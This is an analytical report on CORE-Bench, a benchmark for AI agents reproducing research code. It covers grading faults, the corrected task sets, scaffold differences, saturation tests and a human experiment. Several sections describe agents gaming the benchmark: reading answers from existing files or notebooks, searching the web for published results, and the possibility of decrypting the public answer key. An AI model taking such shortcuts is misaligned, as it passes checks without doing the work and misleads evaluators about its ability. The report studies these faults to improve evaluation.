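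The line between a shortcut and an acceptable way to save effort is not very clear. Under the audit's rule, counting rows in an existing file is a shortcut, but writing a new script for a more complicated calculation is not. Passing with a new script is fairly common. In 390 attempts at tasks on the corrected benchmark, agents gave up on the original code and wrote a replacement 59 times, and 67.8% of those 59 attempts passed. By our calculation, that is about 40 of the 334 passes, or 12%. The figure is approximate because Docent classified the attempts.

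A replacement script that gives the right number may be better evidence for a finding than a rerun, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the authors' program. But computational reproducibility means running the authors' own code, and these agents didn't do that. In the experiment with human participants, Nadgir and colleagues told the agent to reproduce each result "exclusively by running the paper's code". CORE-Bench's grader can't enforce such an instruction, because it checks only report.json.

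It's unclear how much of the 95% came from shortcuts, because Opus 4.5 may not have taken one in all 20 tasks where one was available. In the worst case, 20 of its 42 passes came from shortcuts, and only the other 22, half of the 44 tasks, are evidence that it could rerun a paper's code. The number it passed without shortcuts is probably much higher, since the same agent did well once the team had dealt with them, but nobody could have known this from the score in December.

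### Looking for answers online

An agent can also look for the answer online. The 2024 agent that searched for its capsule on CodeOcean could identify it by the capsule number in the name of its working folder. If the page had loaded, it might have shown the results of the authors' published run.

The later block on CodeOcean keeps agents off one site, but copies of the code, the paper and its supplementary files may be on many others. The 2026 runs may not have used the block, since Nadgir and colleagues state that all their agents had full web access.

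One of those runs was GPT-5.4's attempt on the task with the empty data folder. The agent found a score online, and the grader failed the run because that score came from the wrong experiment. The grader did not fail it for searching, so the agent might have passed if it had picked the right experiment.

The benchmark's answer key partly protects against copying because it contains the output of the code, often with many more digits than the paper prints. An agent that copies 0.49 from a paper will fail if the key contains 0.4929241. The extra digits don't help when the answer is in words, such as the name of a group or the label of a line.

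An agent with web access could also download and decrypt the answers themselves, since the password is public. The audit doesn't report any agent doing this. But Kirgis and colleagues report that on other benchmarks, web-browsing agents went to the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and cybersecurity agents found solutions in blog posts.

### Why nobody noticed earlier

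According to Nadgir and colleagues, these faults went unnoticed because weak agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. In 2024, many runs ended in conflicts between package versions. If an agent fails before downloading a dataset, it won't discover that the dataset is missing, and if it never produces a result, the grader can't wrongly reject a correct answer.

This explains the errors well but the shortcuts less well, because an agent doesn't need to install anything to count rows or read an old notebook. An agent that only took shortcuts could have scored up to 44% (20 of 45), twice what CORE-Agent scored with GPT-4o. The weak agents evidently missed most of these shortcuts, perhaps because they spent their money on installing packages and were bad at finding the relevant file.

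The 2024 agents may also have taken shortcuts without anyone noticing. Siegel and colleagues printed only examples of failures from their logs. If some of the 29 successes behind the 21% score came from existing files, the 2024 agent was even worse at rerunning code than its score suggests, and agents have improved more since then. Finding out would require an audit of the old logs.

More capable agents make such faults easier to find. If several strong agents fail the same task but give the same answer, the error is more likely to be in the answer key than in their work. A failure caused by a broken task is harder to notice when most runs fail anyway.

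### The corrected benchmark

To build CORE-Bench v1.1, the team removed 16 of the 45 tasks, edited 15 and left 14 unchanged. They also added ten of the 27 candidate tasks written for AgentBeats, a competition for AI agents, bringing the total to 39.

The mix of fields changed between the old and new tasks, although the audit describes them as coming from the same distribution. Medicine rose from 13 of 45 tasks (29%) to 16 of 39 (41%), while computer science fell from 18 tasks to 13 and social science from 14 to 10. Of the new tasks, 18 are in Python and 21 are in R.

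CORE-Bench OOD tests whether the scores hold in other fields. Its 19 tasks comprise ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science, one of which takes about 50 minutes to run.

The team tested 20 agents on v1.1 and 12 on OOD, counting each combination of model, scaffold and settings as a separate agent. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Tasks solved | Accuracy | 95% interval |
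|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent | 39 of 39 | 100% | 91.0–100% |
| v1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI | 38 of 39 | 97.4% | 86.8–99.5% |
| v1.1 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning, in Codex CLI | 38 of 39 | 97.4% | 86.8–99.5% |
| v1.1 | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 35 of 39 | 89.7% | 76.4–95.9% |
| OOD | GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI | 19 of 19 | 100% | 83.2–100% |
| OOD | GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning, in Codex CLI | 19 of 19 | 100% | 83.2–100% |
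| OOD | GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI | 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 75.4–99.1% |

Five agents scored 97.4% on v1.1, but GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent solved only 51% of the tasks. On OOD, the lowest score was 84%, but all 12 agents used OpenAI models in the same scaffold.

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions and still work when an agent solves every task. For a perfect score on n tasks, the lower limit is n / (n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The limit is 91% for 39 tasks and 83% for 19, so an agent that solved all 19 OOD tasks might still fail about one in six similar ones.

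The OOD scores have another weakness. In the second round of repairs, the team reviewed the failures in 12 Codex CLI runs, cut the set from 24 tasks to 19, and regraded one task. The final results also come from 12 Codex CLI agents, apparently the same ones. If so, the team looked for faults mainly in the tasks these agents had failed, then reported their scores on the remaining tasks. An agent that now has a perfect score might have solved only 18 of the 24 tasks (75%) before this step. If the removed tasks were really broken, the higher score is the right one. But reviewing only failures can't uncover undeserved passes, and the December regrading had the same problem.

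This is less of a problem for v1.1 because the team looked for shortcuts as well as errors. Removing an unsolvable task tends to raise an agent's score, while removing one with an easy shortcut tends to lower it.

Scores on the old and new versions are hard to compare. Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent rose from 42% on the original tasks to 82% on v1.1. Better grading probably explains part of the gain, but some of the tasks are new and the settings may have changed too. The later runs allowed five hours and 200 steps per task. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code fell from 95.5% on the original tasks, after regrading, to 89.7% on v1.1. That is a change from two failures to four, which could easily be chance. The loss of shortcuts isn't the obvious cause, since five of the seven failures by Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Claude Code were timeouts.

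### Does the correction rescue the result?

The 95% score arguably did not measure how often the agent reran the research. About two-thirds of the tasks had a fault, and the shortcuts alone affected 20 tasks. Anyone who cited the score in early 2026 as proof that agents could reproduce papers was relying on tasks that the benchmark's creators soon removed or rewrote.

But scores remained high on v1.1, where they should have collapsed if the agents had depended on those shortcuts. Of the 20 agents, 12 scored above 92%. The agent with the perfect score solved all ten new tasks, and those with 97.4% solved at least nine. Some developers may have seen the new tasks in the competition, but the tasks weren't in the public benchmark that people had been testing agents on since 2024. When the team ran five of the agents in Codex CLI five more times each, the agents passed 93% of the attempts on average.

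The logs also show shortcuts that failed on the corrected tasks. On the heart study, for example, GPT-5.4 took its answer from a finished notebook and got it wrong. So agents still try to avoid the work when something goes wrong, but doing so leads to wrong answers on at least some of the remaining tasks.

The December score was poor evidence that leading agents can get the code running and find the right result on most tasks of this kind, but that claim turned out to be largely true. The main exception is the roughly 12% of passes on v1.1 in which an agent replaced the authors' code with its own. There may be others, because Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their log analysis was not exhaustive. Docent finds only the behaviour that a rubric describes, and some faults appear only in particular runs. The team plans to keep updating both versions.

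### Can the top agents still be told apart?

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that accuracy on v1.1 is saturated, meaning that the top agents' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Their test comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top scores are also near the highest level that seems attainable. If the top scores are close together but low, they call it stagnation, because a better kind of model might still score higher.

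The test compares the best agent's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. It treats them as indistinguishable if:

s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

The right-hand side is the largest gap that counts as chance under the test. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of tasks, where an ordinary test would use the number itself, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the right-hand side would be so small for the largest benchmarks that almost any difference would count as more than chance.

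That is a reasonable choice for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, but it makes the test very lenient for a small one. The square root of 39 is about 6.2, so the formula treats 39 tasks as about six. On v1.1, the gap between the best agent and the fifth is 2.6 percentage points, well below the 12.4 that the test allows.

By our calculation, this test can distinguish an agent from one with a perfect score only if the agent scores below about 62%. When s₁ is 1, the first term under the root is zero, and the dividing line simplifies to m / (m + 3.84), which is 62% when m is 6.2. An agent that failed 14 of the 39 tasks would therefore count as no different from one that failed none. Of the 20 agents on v1.1, only GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent scores below that line.

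With all 39 tasks, the line rises to about 91%. Eight of the 20 agents fall below that, including Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. This version is probably too strict in turn, because it assumes that an agent with a perfect score would never fail a similar task. A simple alternative is to compare each agent with the perfect one on the tasks that only one of them solved. If the two were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. The same agent would solve all six of six such tasks about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), and all five of five about 6% of the time. By this test, an agent has to fail at least six tasks, a score of 84.6% or lower, before we can distinguish it from the perfect one. Six of the 20 agents scored that low.

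The claim about the top five holds in any case. Even with all 39 tasks, the formula allows a gap of 5.0 points, and the actual gap is 2.6. On OOD, the formula allows 13.8 points with all 19 tasks, and the actual gap is 10.5. But this does not mean that v1.1 can no longer separate good agents from worse ones by accuracy.

The degree of saturation is also less certain than a yes-or-no test suggests. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the top scores converge. The index uses the square root of the number of questions. By our calculation, v1.1 scores 0.85, which they would call high saturation, but only 0.36, or moderate, if we use the full 39 tasks instead. When they made the same change for their 60 benchmarks, the ranking changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

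The top agents look alike partly because there are few tasks. If v1.1 had 390 tasks and the scores stayed the same, the dividing line would be about 99%, and an agent with 97.4% would fall below it. Such a difference might not matter much to someone choosing an agent, but 39 tasks are too few to rule it out.

### Have newer models been tested?

There seem to be no published CORE-Bench scores for models released after June 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey from September, lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as the models used in most of the work it covers, but the best CORE-Bench score it reports is still the 78% from late 2025.

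One agent already has 100% on v1.1, so a newer model couldn't raise the record. Its logs might be more useful than its score, because a stronger agent could find shortcuts that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 missed.

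## What separates agents that get the code running from those that do not?

GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks on CORE-Bench v1.1 in the Codex CLI scaffold, but only 20 in the CORE-Agent scaffold at the same reasoning setting. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent, so success evidently depends on how well a particular model works in a particular scaffold. Agents also pass far more often when they repair the published code than when they write a replacement, although part of that difference may come from when agents choose to rewrite.

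### The same model in different scaffolds

Nadgir and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each on v1.1:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Scaffold from the model's own developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent, a difference far too large to be luck. It solved 17 tasks in Codex CLI that it failed in CORE-Agent, and solved none in CORE-Agent that it failed in Codex CLI. If the two scaffolds suited it equally well, all 17 tasks would favor the same scaffold about once in 65,000 tries. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved each of them in at least one other scaffold, so none of the tasks was beyond the model.

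The smaller differences could be luck, because each score comes from a single run. For example, Opus 4.5 solved three more tasks in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds.

The settings also differed. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and one retry, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and three retries. Some models used extended reasoning in one scaffold but not in another, and GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning in CORE-Agent and high reasoning in OpenCode.

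GPT-5.4 seems to have scored low in CORE-Agent because it stopped too early. The time limits can't explain the score, since it had the most time there. In CORE-Agent, it averaged about as many messages on the tasks it failed (36) as on those it passed (37). In Codex CLI, it needed about 75 messages for the tasks it had failed in CORE-Agent and 70 for those it passed in both, which suggests that the tasks it had failed weren't much harder.

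Most of Opus 4.6's failures in Claude Code were timeouts, so with five hours per task it might have done as well there as in CORE-Agent.

Two scaffolds can also reach the same score by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 tasks. It failed seven tasks in each scaffold, so it must have failed only one task in both. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. They add that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have scored 100% with the right scaffold for every task.

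But chance could produce the same pattern. Two unrelated sets of seven failures among 39 tasks would differ on about 11.5 tasks on average, almost exactly the observed number. Ruling this out would require running each scaffold several times to see whether it keeps failing the same tasks. Picking the right scaffold every time would also require knowing in advance which one would succeed.

### Why did Claude Code do so much better in 2025?

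The differences were just as large on the original CORE-Bench Hard. Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code and 42% in CORE-Agent. It scored 33% in the HAL Generalist Agent, according to HAL's page on the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The Generalist Agent uses the same prompts and tools for every benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons, so instructions written for reproducing papers helped most of the models they tested. But even with these instructions, Opus 4.5 scored far lower than it did in Claude Code, which was not built for this benchmark.

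In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did much better in Claude Code, while Opus 4.1 did slightly worse, which fits the tuning explanation. GPT-5.4 also fits, since it did best in OpenAI's own scaffold. But the older Sonnet 4 gained 13 points in Claude Code too, so the effect isn't confined to the 4.5 models.

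The other explanation, that detailed instructions hinder strong models, does not fit well with Opus 4.6's result. The instructions should have hindered it at least as much as Opus 4.5, yet it had a perfect score in CORE-Agent. They may still hinder some strong models, such as GPT-5.4. Running the same model without the instructions would test this, but neither Kapoor nor Nadgir and colleagues report doing so.

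A scaffold's effect depends on the model on other benchmarks too. Kapoor and colleagues compared two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, and found that Claude models did better in one and OpenAI models in the other.

If tuning is the main cause, it will matter for the software business. Kapoor points out that a company can train a model to suit its own scaffold, while an independent developer has to keep adapting to models that others control. He also asks AI companies to name the scaffold when they publish a score.

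### Reading the answer from a picture

In the logs of the 2026 runs, the same models used a vision model to read figures much more often in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code or Codex CLI. The share of answers they got this way went from 3% in Claude Code to 62% in CORE-Agent for Opus 4.5, from 1% in Codex CLI to 56% in CORE-Agent for GPT-5.4, and from 3% in Claude Code to 31% in CORE-Agent for Opus 4.6. Many questions about figures don't require looking at the figure, because the code also prints the number or an agent can calculate it from the data.

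When the agent had first run the code without trouble, it passed 93% of its attempts to read a figure. It passed 47% when it had abandoned the original code and 60% when it had given up entirely. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these fallbacks.

This may also be why Opus 4.6 did so well in the same scaffold. It read figures about half as often as the other two models, and it didn't always accept the result. On the political news task, for instance, the vision model named the wrong group, and Opus 4.6 caught the error by calculating the answer itself.

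### How did Opus 4.5 get from 42% to 82% in CORE-Agent?

Opus 4.5 solved 19 of 45 tasks (42%) on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent, and 32 of 39 on v1.1. Nadgir and colleagues don't explain the rise. The 42% is unlikely to be just an unlucky run, because *CORE-Agent* lists the same score for Opus 4.5 with and without high reasoning.

Better grading can explain some of the gain. If the old grader had wrongly failed this agent on all eight tasks that the team regraded in December, adding those eight and dropping the task with the dead web address would give it 27 out of 44, or 61%. The later audit found more errors. If all 11 wrong keys, faulty questions and grading errors had made the agent fail a task, correcting them and dropping the four unsolvable tasks would give it 30 out of 41, or 73%. That is close to the highest score that corrections could have produced, and it assumes that the agent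 had done the work properly on all of those tasks.

Easier new tasks can't explain all of it either. Even if the agent solved all ten new tasks on v1.1, it must have solved at least 22 (76%) of the 29 it had faced before. Removing tasks could have raised or lowered the score, depending on whether the agent had passed them.

Opus 4.5 was also tested on the corrected benchmark with Claude Code, and its score rose from 78% to 90%. That gain is much smaller than CORE-Agent's, although Claude Code had less room to improve. Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent shrank from 16 tasks to three. If only the benchmark had changed, we would expect a larger gap between the two scaffolds to remain.

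So something about CORE-Agent or the conditions it ran under probably changed as well. If the 2025 runs had tighter limits than the later ones, many could have ended before the agent finished. Another possible cause is a technical fault. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the harness records a wrong answer if a provider temporarily refuses requests because the agent has sent too many and the agent doesn't retry. There is no evidence that this happened to Opus 4.5.

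The 14 tasks that the team left unchanged would help settle the question, because new grading or new tasks couldn't explain a large improvement on them. Someone could check this in the public logs of both sets of runs. The answer also affects how to interpret the December result, since part of Claude Code's 36-point lead may have come from a problem in CORE-Agent that was fairly easy to fix.

### What caused the remaining failures?

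The comparison of models and scaffolds on v1.1 covers ten runs, or 390 attempts at tasks, because GPT-5.4 ran in Codex CLI at both medium and high reasoning. Agents failed 56 of the attempts. Nadgir and colleagues used Docent, this time with GPT-5.5, to assign one main cause to each failure:

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
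| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on a figure or the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout because a process was slow | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Precision or rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |
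| Attempts | 78 | 78 | 117 | 117 | 390 |

Dependency failures and timeouts together account for 23 of the failures, or 41%. Not all of these were due to setup, since some agents ran out of time while processing data or after finding the right answer.

The table probably also undercounts setup failures, because each failure gets a single label even when one problem leads to another. It lists no dependency failures for Claude Code or CORE-Agent, but package problems led Opus 4.5 to rewrite the drug study's analysis in both scaffolds, and Docent presumably classified the wrong answers as wrong calculations.

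Setup stops a much smaller share of attempts than it did in 2024, even if we attribute every timeout, dependency failure, wrong calculation and run in which the agent gave up to it. Together, these make up 48 of the 390 attempts, or 12%. In 2024, setup may have stopped CORE-Agent with GPT-4o on about 63% of tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

The columns aren't a fair comparison of scaffolds, because they contain different models. Codex CLI ran only GPT-5.4, and Claude Code ran only Opus. GPT-5.4 produced 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, while Opus 4.6 produced none. OpenCode's failures were more evenly spread, with six or seven for each of the three models. Nearly half of them were timeouts, which suggests that a longer time limit would have helped.

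Agents that succeed also run into errors, so errors alone don't separate them from agents that fail. Kapoor and colleagues analysed 1,634 logs from CORE-Bench and two other benchmarks in 2025. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a missing file or a package it couldn't import. But on CORE-Bench, even agents that passed almost never finished a run without a failed tool call.

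Recovering from errors was a better sign of success. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that checked their answers, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are only correlations, and better models may fix errors and check answers more often while also doing other things that help.

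### Repairing the code or rewriting it

Nadgir and colleagues also looked at what agents did when the published code didn't work. Agents passed 95.2% of the 269 attempts in which they found the cause and made a targeted repair, compared with 67.8% of the 59 in which they rewrote code. If the two groups don't overlap, agents passed about 61% of the remaining 62 attempts.

Task difficulty alone doesn't explain why rewrites fail more often than repairs, even if agents rewrite more often on hard tasks. The gap hardly changed when the team looked only at the 26 tasks on which some agents made repairs and others rewrote the code. On those tasks, repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. The numbers for each task are small, though, since 59 rewrites over 26 tasks would average only about two per task.

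This comparison holds the task constant but not the agent. Agents made direct repairs in 82% of attempts in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. On many tasks, the repair may therefore have come from a stronger combination of model and scaffold than the rewrite did. Some of the gap would then reflect differences between the agents rather than the effect of rewriting code.

A more serious problem is that agents often rewrite the code only after failing to repair it, as Opus 4.5 did on the drug study. An attempt counts as a successful repair if the repair works, but as a rewrite if the repair fails and the agent starts again with its own script. This sorting would make repairs look better even if rewriting were a sensible last resort.

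To measure the effect of rewriting, researchers could save the full state of an agent's machine just before it abandons the code, then have one copy keep repairing it and the other rewrite it. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar method, replaying a run from the point of failure with the error corrected, but they lacked the computing budget to do it.

If agents had passed those 59 attempts as often as they passed the ones with repairs, they would have passed about 56 of them instead of 40. The difference between repairing and rewriting could therefore explain at most about 16 of the 56 failures, leaving about 40 with other causes.

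Whatever the cause, anyone using an agent to check a paper has good reason to look for rewrites, since about one in three of them gave a wrong answer.

### Does spending more help?

The most expensive agents weren't the most accurate. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium reasoning and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning both solved 38 tasks on v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

More reasoning made little difference among the highest-scoring agents. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 solved 36 tasks at low reasoning, 37 at medium, and 38 at both high and extra-high. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2025 that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons across nine benchmarks.

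Nadgir and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 hand work to subagents, additional agents that can work at the same time. This didn't noticeably help. GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks without subagents, and 37, 38, 36 and 38 tasks with a limit of one, three, six and nine subagents, respectively.

The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on cost. *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that running Opus 4.5 on the benchmark cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, which is about $2.50 and $8.90 per solved task. HAL's figures leave out the discount for reused text. Nadgir and colleagues did count it on v1.1, but CORE-Agent doesn't use the discount, so reused text costs more there than in other scaffolds.

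### Can an agent tell when it has failed?

A user who knew which answers to distrust could check only those. To test whether agents can identify such answers, Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Codex CLI five more times each and asked the agent at the end of each run how confident it was. The agents passed 93% of the attempts on average, but their average stated confidence was 32%.

The agents' underconfidence is harder to correct for because none of the five seemed to do better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

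Agents' confidence fell as more of their terminal commands failed, but the number of failed commands had no correlation with success. An agent installing old software will usually see many commands fail before it finds a version that works. Agents apparently lower their confidence because of problems they have already solved.

If each trial covered all 39 tasks, there were 975 attempts and about 68 failures. Checking the fifth of the answers with the lowest stated confidence would find about 14 of those failures, the same as checking a random fifth. The estimate for any one agent is uncertain because each failed only about 14 times on average. Asking about confidence in another way might give different results.

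The more accurate agents were also more consistent: they tended to pass or fail the same tasks each time. Higher accuracy accounts for some of this. If an agent has a 98% chance of passing each task, the results of two runs will differ on about 4% of tasks, whereas at 85% they will differ on about 26%. But the most accurate agent also varied least in the number of tokens it used, which doesn't follow from its accuracy.

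### The same agent after an update

A model's accuracy can change a lot between versions of the same scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex CLI and found that its accuracy was "about 40% higher" in version 0.122 than in the later version 0.130.0. In the later version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much text, so it was apparently doing less work before it answered, much as GPT-5.4 did in CORE-Agent.

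It isn't clear whether "40%" means percentage points or a relative difference. GPT-5.1 scored 87% in version 0.122, so its score in the later version would be about 47% if the difference is in points and about 62% if it is relative. Either way, updating the scaffold had an effect comparable to switching to a different one.

This also affects the 93% pass rate in the repeated trials. The team ran four of the models on version 0.130.0 but kept GPT-5.1 on version 0.122, where it did better. If all five had run on 0.130.0, the average would probably have been between 85% and 88%.

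Models can also change without a new version number. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI replaced its DeepSeek R1 model with a newer release under the same name. Another service, OpenRouter, could by default send successive requests to copies of a model that store its numbers with different precision. A researcher who repeats an evaluation later may therefore unknowingly test a different agent.

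## Does success on CORE-Bench carry over to ordinary papers?

High scores on CORE-Bench carry over to some other papers, but the evidence is strongest for papers with complete files and short running times. In a small randomised experiment in 2026, people reproduced results from such papers about twice as fast with an agent as without one. Two other studies that year used papers with fewer of CORE-Bench's advantages. The best agent fully reproduced 78% of the papers in one study, but only 41% in the other even when the authors had released everything it needed.

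### What the filters leave out

Siegel and colleagues filtered papers to make the benchmark practical. But most of the filters also remove a difficulty that researchers face with ordinary code:

| Filter | Difficulty it removes |
|---|---|
| The code is known to run. | Files may be missing, or the code may never have worked. |
| It runs in under 45 minutes. | Some analyses take days, so the agent has to decide what it can afford to run. |
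| The capsule is under 10 GB. | Large datasets are slow to download and may not fit on the disk. |
| The code is in Python or R. | Other papers use Stata, MATLAB or compiled languages, and some of this software needs a paid licence. |
| There is a README. | Without one, the agent has to work out from the files what each script does. |
| A simple command runs the code. | Some analyses consist of many scripts that have to run in a particular order. |
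| The output labels its results. | The agent may have to match an unlabelled number to a table in the paper. |
| Results vary little between runs. | It can be hard to tell random variation from a mistake. |

The first filter probably matters most. When the code is known to run, an agent that hits an error should keep trying, because a solution exists. A researcher with an ordinary paper doesn't know whether the next fix will work or the authors forgot to upload a file, so she also has to decide when to give up.

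The filters also make the papers more alike. Xu and Yang (2026) explain in *Scaling Reproducibility* that reanalysing research on a large scale is expensive because replication packages differ so much in structure, software and documentation. CORE-Bench leaves out much of this variety because it requires a README, a simple command and labelled output. CORE-Bench OOD has the same limitation, since it changes the fields but keeps the same kind of task.

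CORE-Bench also checks only about two results per paper, and an agent can skip any code those results don't need. An agent reproducing a whole paper has many more chances to go wrong.

### A randomised experiment on 20 papers

Nadgir and colleagues relaxed some of these filters in their experiment with human participants. They took ten machine learning papers from a list of award winners at major conferences and ten social science papers from a dataset by the Institute for Replication, which checks published research. The papers didn't need a README or code already confirmed to work. The institute had judged two of the social science papers less than perfectly reproducible.

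They chose one result from each paper as the target. The targets included the number of dialogues in a training dataset, regression coefficients, and the error of a forecasting model.

Five evaluators with master's degrees in data science each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. The team randomised who attempted which paper, in which condition and in what order. Each paper had two or three attempts, at least one in each condition. No evaluator attempted a paper they had seen while helping to select the sample.

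In the assisted sessions, evaluators used Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 at extra-high reasoning. Under the prompt, the agent could change package versions and file paths but not the scientific logic of the code, and it was supposed to ask for help if an error persisted after two or three attempts. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but couldn't use generative AI, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone worked in a ready-made Docker environment that supported Python and R, for up to three hours per session.

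A session succeeded if its result matched the published value after rounding. If the two differed, the evaluator or agent ran the code twice more and checked whether the published value fell within CORE-Bench's 95% prediction interval.

| Outcome | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 | 11 |
| Match within the interval | 3 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 10 |
| Total sessions | 25 | 25 |

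### How much time did the agent save?

Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as assisted ones. Nadgir and colleagues estimated this with a regression on the logarithm of each session's duration:

log(duration) = α + β × manual + paper effect + evaluator effect + error

Here "manual" is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. The paper and evaluator effects account for harder papers and slower evaluators, so β measures the remaining difference between the two conditions. The estimate of β is 0.7485, which corresponds to a ratio of e^0.7485, or about 2.11. The standard error of β is 0.0919, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for the ratio. The interval is wide partly because there were only five evaluators.

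The true saving may be larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. Those five people would have needed more time to finish, but the regression treats their sessions as lasting three hours.

However, the regression includes failed sessions, seven of them assisted. An agent that quickly produces the wrong number shortens the average time without reproducing anything. Comparing only the successful sessions would help, but it would tend to leave out the harder papers.

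The agent did more to help people finish than to help them get the right answer. With it, 18 of 25 sessions succeeded, compared with 15 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Five of the manual sessions ran out of time and counted as failures. Of the 20 that finished, 15 succeeded, or 75%, about the same as the 72% for assisted sessions. This comparison probably favours the manual sessions a little, since people were more likely to run out of time on difficult papers.

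### When did the agent need help?

In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started it. In most of the other six, it needed only a suggestion or an answer to a question, but some mistakes were more serious. In one case, it ran the code on the wrong data sample until the evaluator told it to look up the correct sample in the paper.

In another case, the agent trained models with the code repository's settings instead of the paper's. On CORE-Bench, the repository's settings would normally be correct, because the answer key comes from running the code unchanged. To reproduce a published number, an agent has to notice when the code and the paper differ.

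One agent stopped after a short test because the full analysis required training 40 models, which it estimated would take more than ten days. It agreed with the evaluator to use models that the authors had already trained. Agents rarely have to make such a decision on CORE-Bench because its papers have a 45-minute limit.

After each session, the evaluators recorded where the agent had been useful. They listed environment setup in all 25 sessions, running the code in 23, finding the main scripts in 20 and debugging in 14. These are opinions, and the setup count is less impressive than it looks because every session needed some setup. The record of who did each step is better evidence. The agent installed the dependencies alone in 23 sessions and with the evaluator in the other two, and the installation succeeded every time.

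The number of obstacles depends on how we count them. The evaluators reported 30 blockers in 11 of the assisted sessions. Ten of these, in five sessions, required human intervention. When the team searched the logs with GPT-5.4's help, they found 122 blockers, or almost five per session: 74 during setup, 40 while running the code and eight while extracting or reporting results. The log count is higher partly because it includes anything that delayed the agent, even problems the agent quickly worked around.

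Nadgir and colleagues also compared how agents and people dealt with blockers. The agent at least partly resolved 112 of 114 blockers, while people left 11 of 60 unresolved. In 39 cases, the agent and a person had the same kind of trouble with the same paper. The agent recovered better in 11 of these cases and the person in six, and they did equally well in 22.

The team doesn't explain why this comparison has 114 blockers when the log search found 122. The comparison may cover only the sessions that the agent completed without help, which would make the agent look better.

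### Two papers that nobody matched

Two of the machine learning papers had targets that no session reproduced. One was a 2018 paper on breaking defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. (Nicholas Carlini, whose Claude Code submission led to CORE-Bench being declared solved, co-wrote it.) The target was an accuracy of 0% under one of the defences, but no attempt produced a usable result. The other paper introduced Latxa, a language model for Basque. At least one attempt produced a score, but none came close enough to the published 30.26.

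We can't tell whether these failures were the evaluators' fault or the papers'. The team could only compare its results with the number printed in each paper, which might be wrong or come from a different version of the code.

These two papers account for at most six of the 17 failed sessions, since no paper had more than three attempts. So at least 11 failures were on papers that somebody else matched. Even if all five timeouts were among those 11, at least six sessions failed for another reason on papers that could be matched. One failed attempt, with or without an agent, is therefore weak evidence that a paper can't be reproduced.

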